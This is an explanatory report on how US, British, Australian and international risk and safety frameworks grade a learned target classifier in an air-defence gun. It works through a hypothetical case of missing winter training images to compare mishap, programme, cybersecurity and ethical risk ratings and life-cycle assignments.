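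An operator who has two seconds and only the classifier's label is not an independent safeguard. Category 2 is the closest match, and the index is 1. The match isn't exact, because the display in category 2 calls for an action that prevents a mishap, whereas here the operator's action can cause one. A contractor who wanted the easier grade might argue that the button alone puts the gun in category 3. The official who reviews the grade should ask what the operator can see that the classifier can't influence.

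The grade also depends on the systems around the software. If the airfield later sent the classifier's labels to a missile battery that fires automatically, the classifier would move to category 1 even though its weights hadn't changed. DoD advises engineers to regrade older software when they connect it to other systems.

For Catastrophic hazards, the matrix gives semi-autonomous and autonomous software the same index. The two rows differ only for Critical hazards. If the engineers add the transponder circuit to mode B, and the circuit has time to act, the classifier moves from category 1 to category 2 but its index stays at 1. They must still do the same checks on the classifier, even though the gun is safer.

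This is defensible because the index sets how closely engineers must examine the software, and software that can kill somebody deserves the closest examination whether or not a safeguard might catch its errors. The safeguard still counts in the ordinary risk matrix because it makes a mishap less likely. But an official who sees only "index 1" can't tell whether anything could stop a wrong shot, so they also need to see the control category.

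### What the checks mean for a learned model

The practical difference between index 1 and index 2 is the analysis of code. In the task table of the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, five tasks apply only at the highest level of rigor:

- tracing every path through the safety functions to confirm that it leads where it should and that there is no unused code
- verifying that every variable and statement in safety-critical code has a predefined behaviour that serves its purpose
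- walking through the safety-critical code in detail
- inspecting the code for ways it could contribute to a fault
- designing tests that achieve "modified condition/decision coverage"

The last of these is easiest to see in code. For example, a gun may fire only if the track is hostile, the track is in range, and the operator has confirmed. A weaker kind of coverage, which the guide requires from index 2 upwards, needs each condition and the overall decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Two tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Modified condition/decision coverage needs evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four tests, one with every condition true and three with a single condition false. If a programmer types "or" instead of "and" before the operator's confirmation, the code will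 pass the first two tests but fail the stricter set, because the gun will fire without confirmation.

Nobody can do the same for the classifier's weights, because no single weight has a predefined behaviour to verify. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, concluded that engineers probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function. Testing every possible input instead would take too much computing time, even for small systems.

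A coverage target can also be too easy to meet. The program that runs a neural network is usually short and multiplies and adds in much the same way for every input, so processing a single track may execute nearly all of its statements. Engineers could achieve almost complete coverage without knowing how the classifier treats helicopters at dusk.

Moving to index 2 removes the code analysis but leaves the analysis of requirements and design, which is also difficult. Engineers normally verify software against a specification of what it should do in each situation. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a learned model has no such explicit specification, because its developers define its behaviour indirectly, through the data and the training objective. The gun's engineers can write "label no helicopter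 hostile", but they can't write down what makes an image a helicopter, which may be why they need a learned model.

Under Table VI, if the engineers can't complete the code analysis for mode B, the programme has to record the classifier's contribution as High risk. The programme manager can't pay for the missing work instead, because nobody knows how to do it. If the design analysis for mode A is also incomplete, its classifier contributes a Serious risk even with good safeguards. The scheme therefore doesn't prohibit learned models in weapons, but more senior people have to decide whether to accept a risk that the engineers can't fully examine. That seems right for mode B, but the scheme is less useful for comparing classifiers, since a carefully tested one and a carelessly tested one would both be rated High.

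A programme could avoid the High rating by tailoring the tasks. The joint authorities' guide allows this if both the buyer and the developer approve, and recommends changing which levels a task applies to instead of rewording the task. Dropping code inspection for the classifier would make the paperwork complete, but the programme would know no more about the classifier. Replacing the inspection with checks on the training data would be better, but none of the tasks in the 2018 guide mentions training data.

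Much of the guide is still useful for the gun. The firing lock, the transponder circuit's logic and the range calculation can all be written code, so engineers can carry out all of the guide's tasks on them. The guide also calls for separating highly critical functions from less critical ones at index 1 and 2, and the same idea would help keep the classifier apart from the code that can overrule it. After any change to a safety function with an index of 3 or lower, engineers must repeat all of its tests, so retraining the classifier would require a full retest.

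### Counting what is left when the software is wrong

An appendix to MIL-STD-882E contains a different scale, which may suit learned models better. Engineers start from a software defect and count the independent interlocks or human actions that would still prevent a Catastrophic or Critical mishap:

| Safeguards left | Risk level |
|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

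If the defect is that the classifier tends to mistake helicopters for drones, mode B has no safeguard and rates High. Adding the transponder circuit would lower the rating to Serious. Mode A with both the circuit and a properly informed operator would rate Medium. Engineers can count these safeguards without examining the model's weights, and the scale reflects the safeguard that the criticality matrix leaves out.

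The appendix is only guidance, and the count is crude. It leaves out how often the classifier errs and how reliable each safeguard is. It also depends on the safeguards being independent. A helicopter with a broken transponder, flying at dusk, could defeat the circuit, the classifier and the operator's camera together, even though the count would show two safeguards left.

### Advice that people tend to follow

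Software that only advises people can get a much easier grade than software that acts. In category 4, a Catastrophic hazard gives an index of 3, which requires no analysis of design or code. A contractor might describe the classifier in mode A as a decision aid and propose this category, arguing that the human makes the decision.

Under the standard's definitions, that would be wrong, because category 4 covers only safety-related information, which can't lead to anything worse than a Marginal mishap. Advice that could lead to a death is safety-critical and belongs in category 2 or 3. The matrix's category 4 cells under Catastrophic and Critical are therefore unnecessary, and engineers may use them simply because they are there. DoD could remove the ambiguity by deleting both cells.

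Even category 3 depends on an operator who checks the advice. Kroll and Berzins warn that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. People come to depend on the automation, tire of alarms, lose track of the machine's mode and lose skills they no longer practise. An operator who has seen the classifier give 500 correct labels in a row may confirm the next one without looking at the camera picture. The control category would stay the same, because it reflects the software's design and not how people use it.

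### Two meanings of "High"

MIL-STD-882E states that the criticality matrix, which leaves out probability, "is not an assessment of risk", and its appendix warns against confusing criticality with risk. A low index means engineers must examine the software more closely, not that the design is unacceptable. Yet Table VI converts the index into High, Serious, Medium or Low, the same labels as the ordinary risk matrix.

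A High risk can mean either that a severe mishap is too likely or that nobody has finished checking the software. An official needs to know which, because the first calls for a safer design and the second for more evidence. The two methods can also give different risk levels for the same hazard. If the gun's engineers judge a fatal mishap to be Improbable but haven't completed the code analysis, the risk matrix gives Medium and Table VI gives High.

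Table VI can also give a lower rating than the risk matrix. Suppose a software function in category 3 could cause a Marginal mishap. Its index is 4, so if the programme skips the required tests, Table VI rates the software's contribution as Low. The risk matrix never rates a Marginal hazard below Medium unless engineers eliminate it. The two ratings don't formally contradict each other, because Table VI rates the software's contribution and the matrix rates the hazard as a whole. But someone reading the hazard tracking system could easily take "Low" as a good result and not realise that the programme skipped the required tests.

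The best argument for Table VI is that ignorance about a dangerous function is a reason for concern. DoD advises engineers in its appendix to treat insufficient evidence as risk. Otherwise, a programme might skip the tests and report no risk. It makes sense for missing evidence to reach the same senior officials as a known danger, but the label "unverified, accept as High" would be clearer, so that nobody mistakes a gap in the evidence for an estimate.

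### Proposals to adapt the scheme

The Navy's 2021 proposals concentrated on giving learned models less control. Nagy and Sivapragasam, whose work the Navy's weapon safety office funded, made category 3 the goal for any software that could contribute to a Catastrophic hazard. They tried their ideas on an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous, valuable packages, and handing one to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. They found that the functional hazard analysis worked unchanged up to the point of assigning an index, because neither the severity nor the control category depends on whether the function is learned.

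Their additions come after that point. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of the cases it will handle. A single point triggers extra questions, so practically every learned model would face them. Engineers then have to explain whether ordinary code could do the job, and whether a person or a conventional device could check the result. If no such check is possible, they document the model's weaknesses and where its training data came from. Other questions cover corrupted inputs and how well the data match the conditions of use. For the gun, the question about ordinary code might be the most valuable, since a simple rule about speed and size could perhaps exclude most airliners before they reach the classifier.

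Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, went further, arguing that if engineers add human involvement to a function, its criticality falls and "no code check is required". This gives too much credit to human involvement, because under the standard a lethal function stays at index 1 if the operator has only the classifier's label. It also gives a programme that can't analyse its model's code a strong reason to add a token operator control and call it a safeguard.

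Nagy and Miller's method for designing human involvement is more convincing than this shortcut. Engineers break a mission into tasks, list the abilities each task needs, and colour each performer green, yellow, orange or red according to how well they can supply those abilities. They then ask whether the human and the machine can observe, predict and direct each other. In recognising a helicopter, an operator with a separate camera might be green, while one with only the classifier's label would be red. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colours are subjective, but the red rating would show that the operator is not an effective safeguard. In their version of the robot example, the user can check the recipient by eye, abort the delivery, take manual control or switch from the learned recognition method to a conventional one.

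The Air Force had meanwhile considered giving AI its own grading scheme. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), conference slides that give the speaker's personal views, describes a January 2021 draft of 882F that was to include an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, both then still under development. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and blamed the old assumption that software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. That diagnosis is only partly right, because a classifier whose weights stay fixed between updates can be entirely deterministic and still be impossible to check by reading it.

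Green also describes Nagy's 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI, which cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. How many a programme applies depends on how much confidence it needs in the function. The tasks would fill the largest gap in the scheme by giving engineers work they can do on a learned model. According to Green, the possible updates to the standard in August 2023 included level-of-rigor tasks for AI, a plan for managing safety data and a handbook on machine learning. The joint software safety authorities are among the specialist groups attached to the working group reviewing the standard, according to DeLuca and Vega.

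In May 2024, Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* reported that the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command had begun updating its software safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, without waiting for a new standard. The office planned to adapt the criteria for control authority, severity and level of rigor to AI. Mutuel's slides divide AI into six levels, from augmenting a person to making decisions that nobody can override. The office expected to certify systems at every level except the last. The levels also separate decisions that a person can override from those that nobody can, a distinction the criticality matrix does not make for lethal hazards.

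Mutuel also proposes supplementing the usual analyses with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts first define the losses they want to avoid, then map who or what controls each process, identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could come about. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the gun might be failing to fire at a hostile drone, firing at a helicopter, firing so late that shells land in the town, and continuing to fire after the drone has gone. None of these requires a component to fail, so the method suits a classifier's mistakes. According to Mutuel, a trial on Army aviation systems revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases. But STPA doesn't determine how much testing is enough, so engineers would still need a level of rigor, and Mutuel describes the approach as an avenue rather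 than a complete solution.

DoD has also published advice outside the standard. *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announces a guide for managers of unmanned systems. The guide contains safety precepts for running a programme and for designing and operating a system, along with an assessment of the state of AI. Such precepts can help a programme choose a safer design, but they don't replace the missing checks for index 1.

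Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly finds that AI differs from ordinary software most in its detailed requirements and their verification, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in a safety case. It doesn't yet think a solution can be prescribed "without architectural mitigation", which means arranging the rest of the system so that an error in the AI can't cause harm unchecked. For the gun, that would mean putting the transponder circuit, the mechanical stops and a separate camera around the classifier, whatever index the classifier receives.

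## Separate matrices for programme, cyber and ethical risk

The scales in MIL-STD-882E all concern mishaps. But a weapons programme can also run late, an enemy can tamper with its data, and the system it fields can treat people unfairly. DoD has a separate method for assessing each of these risks. One flaw in the gun's classifier can therefore appear in several documents, with ratings that look alike but measure different things.

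Suppose the classifier's training images all date from April to October, but the airfield has snow from December to March. The training images then include no aircraft against snow.

### Programme risk

The main text for programme managers is the Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023), which replaced a 2017 edition. The guide is advisory and leaves the details of safety to MIL-STD-882. It is still in use, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Modernization Process Model v16.3* (2025) incorporates it.

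A risk here is a possible future event that would hurt the programme's cost, schedule or performance. If the event has already happened or is certain to happen, it is an "issue", and managers rate only its consequence. An "opportunity" is a possible future benefit.

Likelihood has five levels. Level 1, "Not Likely", runs from just over 1% to 20%. The next three levels each cover another 20 percentage points, and level 5, "Near Certainty", runs from just over 80% to 99%. Consequence also has five levels, which managers judge against the programme's baseline, meaning its approved cost, dates and performance. DoD gives these sample criteria for large programmes:

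| Level | Cost | Schedule | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Critical | 10% or more over the baseline | Misses a baseline deadline | Fails a key requirement or can't meet mission objectives |
| 4 Significant | 5% to just under 10% over | Comes within two months of a deadline, or reaches units more than six months late | Needs workarounds to meet mission objectives |
| 3 Moderate | 1% to just under 5% over | Meets baseline dates, but other important events may slip | Misses a lower-level technical requirement |
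| 2 Minor | Under 1% over | Slips a little, but meets all important dates | Falls slightly, with little effect on objectives |
| 1 Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The highest of the three consequence levels counts. Managers combine it with the likelihood in a five-by-five matrix:

| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | Moderate | High | High | High |
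| 4 | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| 3 | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| 2 | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

DoD suggests writing each risk as an "if–then" statement and including the cause, if known. For the gun, the cause is the lack of winter images. If the classifier fails its winter accuracy test, then the programme will have to wait for snow, collect images and retrain it, and the gun will reach the airfield seven months late.

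Suppose the engineers estimate a 70% chance of failure, which is likelihood 4. The extra work would add 2% to the cost (level 3), the delay is level 4, and winter accuracy is a lower-level technical requirement (level 3). The consequence is the highest of these levels, 4, so the risk is High. Using the highest level ensures that a modest cost doesn't lower the rating of a long delay, but a risk that scores 4 on all three counts gets the same rating as one that scores 4 on schedule alone.

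DoD warns that the levels are ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Managers should therefore avoid scores such as 2.4, which suggest more precision than the assessment has.

When managers have real figures, they can use expected costs and savings to help set priorities. In one of DoD's examples, a 40% chance of losing $36 million has an expected cost of $14.4 million. Spending $2 million to remove that risk would save an expected $12.4 million net. DoD treats the financial return as only one factor, and a threat to a key performance requirement should normally come first even if the return is lower.

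### Cybersecurity risk

Cybersecurity staff begin with the damage a security failure could do. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies the department's usual method to AI. Staff consider the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in a system. The gun's information would lose confidentiality if an enemy copied the classifier's weights to search for its blind spots, integrity if somebody altered the training data, and availability if an attack shut down the classifier as drones approached.

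For each property, staff rate the potential impact of a loss as low, moderate or high. These ratings make up the system's security category, which determines the initial list of controls (safeguards such as limits on who can change the data). The guide's appendix matches known kinds of attack on AI to controls that could counter them. A programme may depart from the initial list if it documents the reasons, and it must track any risk that remains as a result. An authorising official then decides whether the system may operate.

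The missing winter images don't change the gun's security category, because the category reflects how much damage a loss of integrity would do, and nobody has tampered with the data. If an intruder had deleted the images, the classifier would have the same weakness, but a security failure would have caused it. DoD leaves AI performance to other guidance, so permission to operate on cybersecurity grounds is no evidence that the gun can recognise a helicopter in snow.

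The guide, dated 14 July 2025, supports DoD Instruction 8510.01, which sets out the Risk Management Framework, DoD's process for securing and authorising its systems. On 24 September, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Officials said the "previous" framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work, and promised automation and continuous monitoring instead. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, the construct replaces the framework.

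The legal position is less clear. The instruction presumably stays in force until DoD cancels or rewrites it, because a press announcement is not one of DoD's formal issuances. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, an undated page from DoD's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, still refers readers to the instruction and doesn't mention the construct.

Most of the AI guide should work under either process. The announcement contains no new impact scale and doesn't mention AI. Both documents encourage "inheritance", in which a model relies on the protections of the computers it runs on, and "reciprocity", in which one organisation reuses another's security assessment.

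The guide's timing for reviews fits the construct less well. In the guide, DoD recommends reconsidering an AI system's category at least whenever the system comes up for re-authorisation. Under the construct, DoD wants authorisation to be continuous, so the system may never come up for re-authorisation. The gun's programme could instead review the category each time it retrains the classifier. The guide also covers decommissioning, whereas the construct's phases end with operations. The programme should keep that part of the guide, because an enemy could still learn from the weights of a retired classifier.

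### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Department of Defense (DoD) AI office published the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 to help programmes apply DoD's ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The toolkit includes a voluntary scoring method, the *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR).

Assessors sort risks into six groups: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. Before scoring, they decide for themselves what would count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. They then choose one of four probability levels: very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (81–100%). In DoD's example, a risk with extreme consequences scores 12 if it is likely and 4 if it is very unlikely. These scores are consistent with numbering each scale from 1 to 4 and multiplying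 the two numbers, which would make 16 the maximum.

After choosing mitigations, assessors score each risk again and add up the scores in each group. DoD suggests, as an example, accepting a system if every risk scores below 6, no group totals 30 or more, and there is no risk of harm to people or the environment. A gun always poses a risk of harm to people, so its programme would have to set other limits. A system that doesn't meet its limits can still be fielded, but that decision should go to a higher level.

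Adding the scores makes the total depend on how finely assessors divide the risks. If they list snow, frost and low winter sun separately, the lack of winter images counts three times, although one set of new images might fix all three. Adding also gives three unrelated risks that each score 4 the same total, 12, as one likely and extreme risk. The separate limit on each risk would catch the likely and extreme one, but only if the decision-maker sets that limit.

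DAGR also counts risk that one AI system passes to another. If the gun's classifier depends on an AI system that tracks objects, assessors estimate the strength of that dependence as a percentage, multiply the tracker's group totals by it and add the results to the classifier's totals. In DoD's example, a total of 7 and a dependence of 30% add 2.1 points. Considering how one system's errors affect another is sensible, but this method can produce fractional scores, which DoD advises programme managers to avoid.

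DAGR's advice on the order of work is more useful. Assessors deal with data first, then infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model, because flaws in the data weaken everything that depends on them. For the gun, they would look for gaps in the data, such as the missing winter images, before adjusting the classifier.

The questionnaire in the Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* also asks programmes to write "statements of concern", which are short descriptions of ethical, legal or policy matters to follow throughout a system's life. They can cover opportunities as well as risks. Each needs an estimated impact and likelihood, a way to track its priority and options for mitigation. The instructions for writing the statements set no numerical scale.

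A statement for the gun might be: "The classifier may mistake air ambulances for drones more often in winter, which would put patients and crews in more danger." The engineers could call the impact severe and the likelihood low. Unlike a bare score, the sentence names the people at risk, which helps a reader judge whether the proposed mitigation would protect them. But two programmes could mean different things by "severe", so an official couldn't rank the programmes' concerns by these words alone.

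### Australia's method

Australian researchers proposed a simpler set of tools. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, drew on a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 people from 45 organisations. The method starts with a checklist of six tasks:

- describe the military context
- explain which decisions the AI supports
- explain how it works with human operators, and how to prevent misuse
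- explain which frameworks the developers will use
- bring in experts to guide development
- verify and validate the system

The second tool, the Ethical AI Risk Matrix, is a table rather than a grid of likelihood and consequence. It has one row for each project activity, and columns for the ethical issue, the risk, the planned actions, the timeline, the outcome, the person responsible and the current status. In the example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the work is half finished and the risk is "High", though that term is not defined.

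The risk column records "the risk to the project objectives" if nobody addresses the issue. The example lists more support from stakeholders as a possible benefit of removing the bias. The rating is therefore closer to programme risk than to harm. A project could rate an injustice as low risk because the victims have no influence over the project, which seems wrong for an ethical assessment. A second column for harm to the people affected would fix this.

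For larger programmes whose ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The plan covers the system's setting and decisions, its human operators, protections against misuse, the ethical frameworks and experts the contractor used, and the tests. It also contributes to the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Devitt and colleagues don't specify the threshold. A gun that can kill people should surely be above it, but in less obvious cases a contractor could argue that the system is above or below it.

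The method has no official force, and the draft plan carries a notice that it isn't an official Defence document. Devitt and Copeland (2021) reported in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that Australia had not yet adopted an AI governance framework for its defence organisation. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the research agency that published the method, recommended in a follow-up report a comprehensive set of definitions and more tools to help people find the parts relevant to them.

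Official policy came later, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). It requires lawful use, adherence to five groups of principles, and controls proportionate to the likely and potential consequences. A named official must document and accept each system's risks, limitations and controls. This makes the duty to manage AI risk much firmer than it was in 2021, but the policy gives staff no common way to rate that risk. It contains no matrix or rating scale, and its list of related documents omits the 2021 method.

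### One gap in the data, seven ratings

Suppose the engineers estimate a 1 in 20,000 chance that the gun, in mode A and without winter training, will shoot down a crewed aircraft in any one winter. They could then rate the missing images as follows:

| Method | What they rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mishap matrix | Shooting down a crewed aircraft | 1D, Serious |
| Software criticality index | How closely to examine the classifier | 1 or 2, with or without winter images |
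| RIO matrix | A seven-month delay after a failed test | High |
| Cybersecurity category | Damage if somebody altered the data | High for integrity, with or without winter images |
| DAGR | Shooting down a crewed aircraft | 4 |
| Statement of concern | Extra danger to patients and crews in winter | Severe impact, low likelihood |
| Australian matrix | Threat to the project's objectives | High, in the assessors' opinion |

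These ratings could all be correct. The RIO rating is High because the classifier will probably fail a test, while the mishap rating is Serious because a fatal error is unlikely but would be terrible. Two of the ratings would not change even if the programme collected a million winter images.

The choice of event affects the score as much as the choice of scale. The shootdown scores 4 under DAGR. The result is 12 if the assessors instead rate "the classifier performs badly in snow", which has a probability of 70%, and call the consequence extreme because an aircraft might be lost. The second score is wrong because it combines the probability of a common event with the consequence of a rare one. Assessors can avoid this error by writing down one event and rating both its probability and its consequence.

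Adding the ratings would make no sense, even if they were all converted to numbers, because they describe different events and several count the same gap in the data. A total would also let a reduction in one kind of risk offset an increase in another. If the programme skipped the winter test and fielded the gun on time, the total would fall because there would be no delay, but the danger to helicopters would remain. If it banned the gun from firing in snow, it would remove that danger but leave the airfield without the gun's protection for part of the year. Under the RIO guide, that would be a certain failure to meet mission objectives, and so an issue with consequence 5. Officials have to choose between these outcomes, and a total would not show them that choice.

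### One register or several

The US Department of Defense (DoD) favours bringing the different kinds of risk together. It advises programmes to develop a way of mapping cybersecurity risks into their management process, and to show high safety risks beside other programme risks at major decisions.

The best reason for a single register is that one fix can reduce several risks. New winter images would make a shootdown less likely, improve the chance of passing the test and address the statement of concern. If the safety, schedule and ethics staff keep separate lists, each group sees only part of the benefit and may decide that the images cost too much. Each may also assume that another group is collecting them.

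A single register is harmful when every risk has to be rated on one scale. The RIO likelihood scale starts just above 1%, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of a shootdown is too small for it. If the engineers round the likelihood up to level 1 and choose the highest consequence, level 5, the rating is Moderate, below the High rating for a seven-month delay. If the chance were a hundred times greater, at 1 in 200, the mishap matrix would rate it High but the RIO rating would still be Moderate. The RIO consequence criteria also don't include deaths, so the engineers would have to justify level 5 by the shootdown's effect on the programme.

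DoD tells programmes to use their military service's mapping method, which might avoid these results. But programmes that follow its advice to display "high" safety risks could leave out the winter hazard, because its 1D rating is only Serious. A manager who looks at the programme's top few risks might then see the delay but not the possible deaths.

A detailed list of the classifier's weaknesses would help an attacker, so it should be kept apart from the schedule and shown to fewer people. The government and the contractor may also rank risks differently, and DoD acknowledges that the type of contract can affect how each handles them. For example, a contractor that loses money for every month of delay has a reason to put the delay at the top of a shared list.

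The programme could get most of the benefits by sharing a register of causes while keeping the ratings separate. "No winter images" would be one entry, with one person responsible for the fix. The entry would list the mishap rating, the programme rating and any others that apply, each with the event it describes, but no overall score. Sensitive details could stay in a restricted file. The programme would close the entry only when the staff responsible for each rating agreed that the new images had dealt with their part of the problem.

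## Assigning risk work to life-cycle phases

A register entry such as "no winter images" needs an owner, a date for checking whether the gap exists and a date for fixing it. Armed forces usually set such dates by dividing a system's life into phases and assigning analyses to each one. This works well for a gun barrel, which engineers design, test and then build, but less well for the classifier, because its developers may collect data, train and test again long after the gun enters service.

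A stage is a period in a system's life, such as development or retirement. Risk management is a process, meaning an activity that people can carry out in any stage and repeat as needed.

### Stages and processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288

The main international standard for systems engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, is based on this distinction. ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publish it jointly. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), describes processes that support a system from conception to retirement. It leaves the choice of life-cycle model to the project, so a programme can follow the standard whether it has three stages or twelve. An earlier edition listed concept, development, production, utilisation, support and retirement as examples of stages, according to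 Wikipedia's *ISO/IEC 15288*.

A companion series, 24748, explains how to apply the standard. The part for defence programmes, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 7* (2026), covers 30 processes in four groups:

- **Agreement (2 processes):** acquisition and supply, which connect the buyer and the supplier.
- **Organisational project-enabling (6):** what an organisation provides for all its projects, such as trained staff, infrastructure and quality management.
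- **Technical management (8):** planning, assessment and control, decisions, risk, configuration, information, measurement and quality assurance.
- **Technical (14):** the engineering itself, from mission analysis and requirements through design, verification and operation to disposal.

The risk management process is meant to identify, analyse, treat and monitor risk continuously throughout the life cycle. For the gun, it would be running when DoD signs the contract, when the company chooses training images and when the airfield changes its flying hours.

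The drawback of a continuous duty is that it has no deadline, so a busy team can keep putting it off. Stages help because managers can hold a system in one until certain work is complete. For instance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 1* (2024) gives the concept stage a purpose and expected outcomes. Another part, 24748-8, sets entry, exit and success criteria for technical reviews on defence programmes, according to IEEE. The gun's programme could make checking the image dates one of its exit criteria.

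The defence part, 24748-7, adapts the processes for use in contracts. It specifies the outputs a supplier may owe, and the contract must include a way to determine whether the supplier has conformed. It defines no military stages of its own and refers US programmes to DoD Instruction 5000.02, NATO programmes to the NATO publication AAP-20, and other programmes to the buyer's own model.

### What ISO/IEC 5338 adds for AI

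ISO/IEC 5338 adapts these processes to AI. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). Some processes stay as they are in the general standards, and others come with advice on AI. Three are new:

- **Knowledge acquisition:** gathering human expertise and putting it into a form that a system can use.
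- **AI data engineering:** acquiring data and preparing it for training and testing.
- **Continuous validation:** testing the model after deployment.

An earlier standard, ISO/IEC 22989, included continuous validation only for systems that keep learning in use. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to systems with fixed weights, which is right because the world can change while a model stays the same. Snow at the airfield would be "data drift", a change in the inputs. If the police began to fly their own drones there, that would be "concept drift", a change in the correct label for some tracks even though the tracks looked the same.

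To detect either kind of drift, the programme needs to know what each object really was. The operator's confirmations are unreliable evidence of this if the operator mostly follows the classifier. Transponder records would be better, but they would miss helicopters whose transponders are off.

ISO/IEC 5338 adds no mandatory risk management activities to those in the general standards. It refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk that is not meant for safety or security, so the gun's engineers would still need MIL-STD-882E. It does require an audit trail for any AI system related to safety, covering where the data came from, how the source was validated, the risk analysis and the main decisions. If the trail included the dates of the images, the missing winter would be easy to notice.

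The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists new decisions that a learned system can require, including retiring it, resetting and retraining it, or updating the specification and contract "to reflect the learned behaviour". The last option is risky for weapons. If the classifier began to label slow helicopters hostile, a programme could remove the discrepancy by rewriting the requirement. It should allow such a rewrite only after a new risk assessment.

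### DoD's acquisition pathways

DoD Instruction 5000.02 divides acquisition into six pathways, so the stages vary by pathway. Under the major capability pathway, which suits large weapons, a programme analyses possible solutions, matures the technology, completes the engineering, produces the system, and then operates and supports it. The software pathway has only a planning phase and an execution phase, and the programme releases working software repeatedly during execution. The other four pathways cover urgent needs, rapid prototyping and fielding, business systems, and services.

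The gun's programme might use the major capability pathway for the barrel and mount, and the software pathway for the classifier. The classifier could then change several times between reviews of the gun, so somebody would have to check that each version still suited the hardware.

In November 2025 DoD announced that it would replace its acquisition system with a "Warfighting Acquisition System", with executives in charge of whole portfolios of programmes. The main aim was to speed up acquisition. The defence part of the 24748 series, published three months later, still refers US programmes to Instruction 5000.02.

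A new DoD instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction requires DoD organisations to determine the risks of each AI-enabled capability, verify its performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them in operation. These duties apply to deployment and use, which every pathway for equipment or software includes. DoD organisations must also record the models, versions and significant datasets that they use "to generate or test software". That wording fits AI that writes code better than the gun, and a contractor could argue that it doesn't cover the classifier's training images.

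### Which hazard analysis belongs to which phase

Appendix A of MIL-STD-882E matches 25 optional tasks to five phases, which correspond to those of the major capability pathway. The Department of Defense marks each task as generally applicable, selectively applicable, applicable to design changes or not applicable. These are seven of the tasks:

| Task | Analysing solutions | Developing technology | Engineering | Production | Operations |
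|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard list | Generally | Selectively | Selectively | Design changes | Design changes |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Selectively | Generally | Selectively | Design changes | Design changes |
| Functional hazard analysis | Selectively | Generally | Generally | Design changes | Design changes |
| System hazard analysis | No | Generally | Generally | Design changes | Design changes |
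| Operating and support hazard analysis | Selectively | Generally | Generally | Generally | Selectively |
| Safety verification | No | Selectively | Generally | Generally | Selectively |
| Review of changes, deficiencies and mishaps | No | Selectively | Generally | Generally | Generally |

Most of the analysis comes early, when changing the design is still cheap. But the functional hazard analysis, which shows what would happen if the classifier gave a wrong label, is only selectively applicable in the first phase. The gun's programme should ask for it then, because it may be deciding in that phase whether to use a learned model.

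Once a system is in operation, nine of the ten hazard analyses apply only to design changes. When the new hospital brings more helicopters, the gun's design does not change, so the table gives no reason to repeat any of the nine. The programme office must still watch for new hazards after fielding, but a contractor who works only from the table could miss this duty.

The standard's software appendix divides development into eight phases, from requirements through design and code to formal qualification testing. None of these phases is for collecting data, so the list does not cover the missing winter images. The engineers could treat the choice of images as part of the requirements, but they would have to think of that themselves.

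### SHIELD

DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit has its own sequence, called SHIELD. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out seven phases:

1. **Intake.** The programme describes the use, identifies the people affected, starts the ConOps and checks whether suitable data exist.
2. **Ideation.** It defines requirements, assesses risks and writes statements of concern.
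3. **Assessment.** It examines the data and decides whether AI suits the task.
4. **Development or acquisition.** It settles documentation, access for audits and a schedule for retraining.
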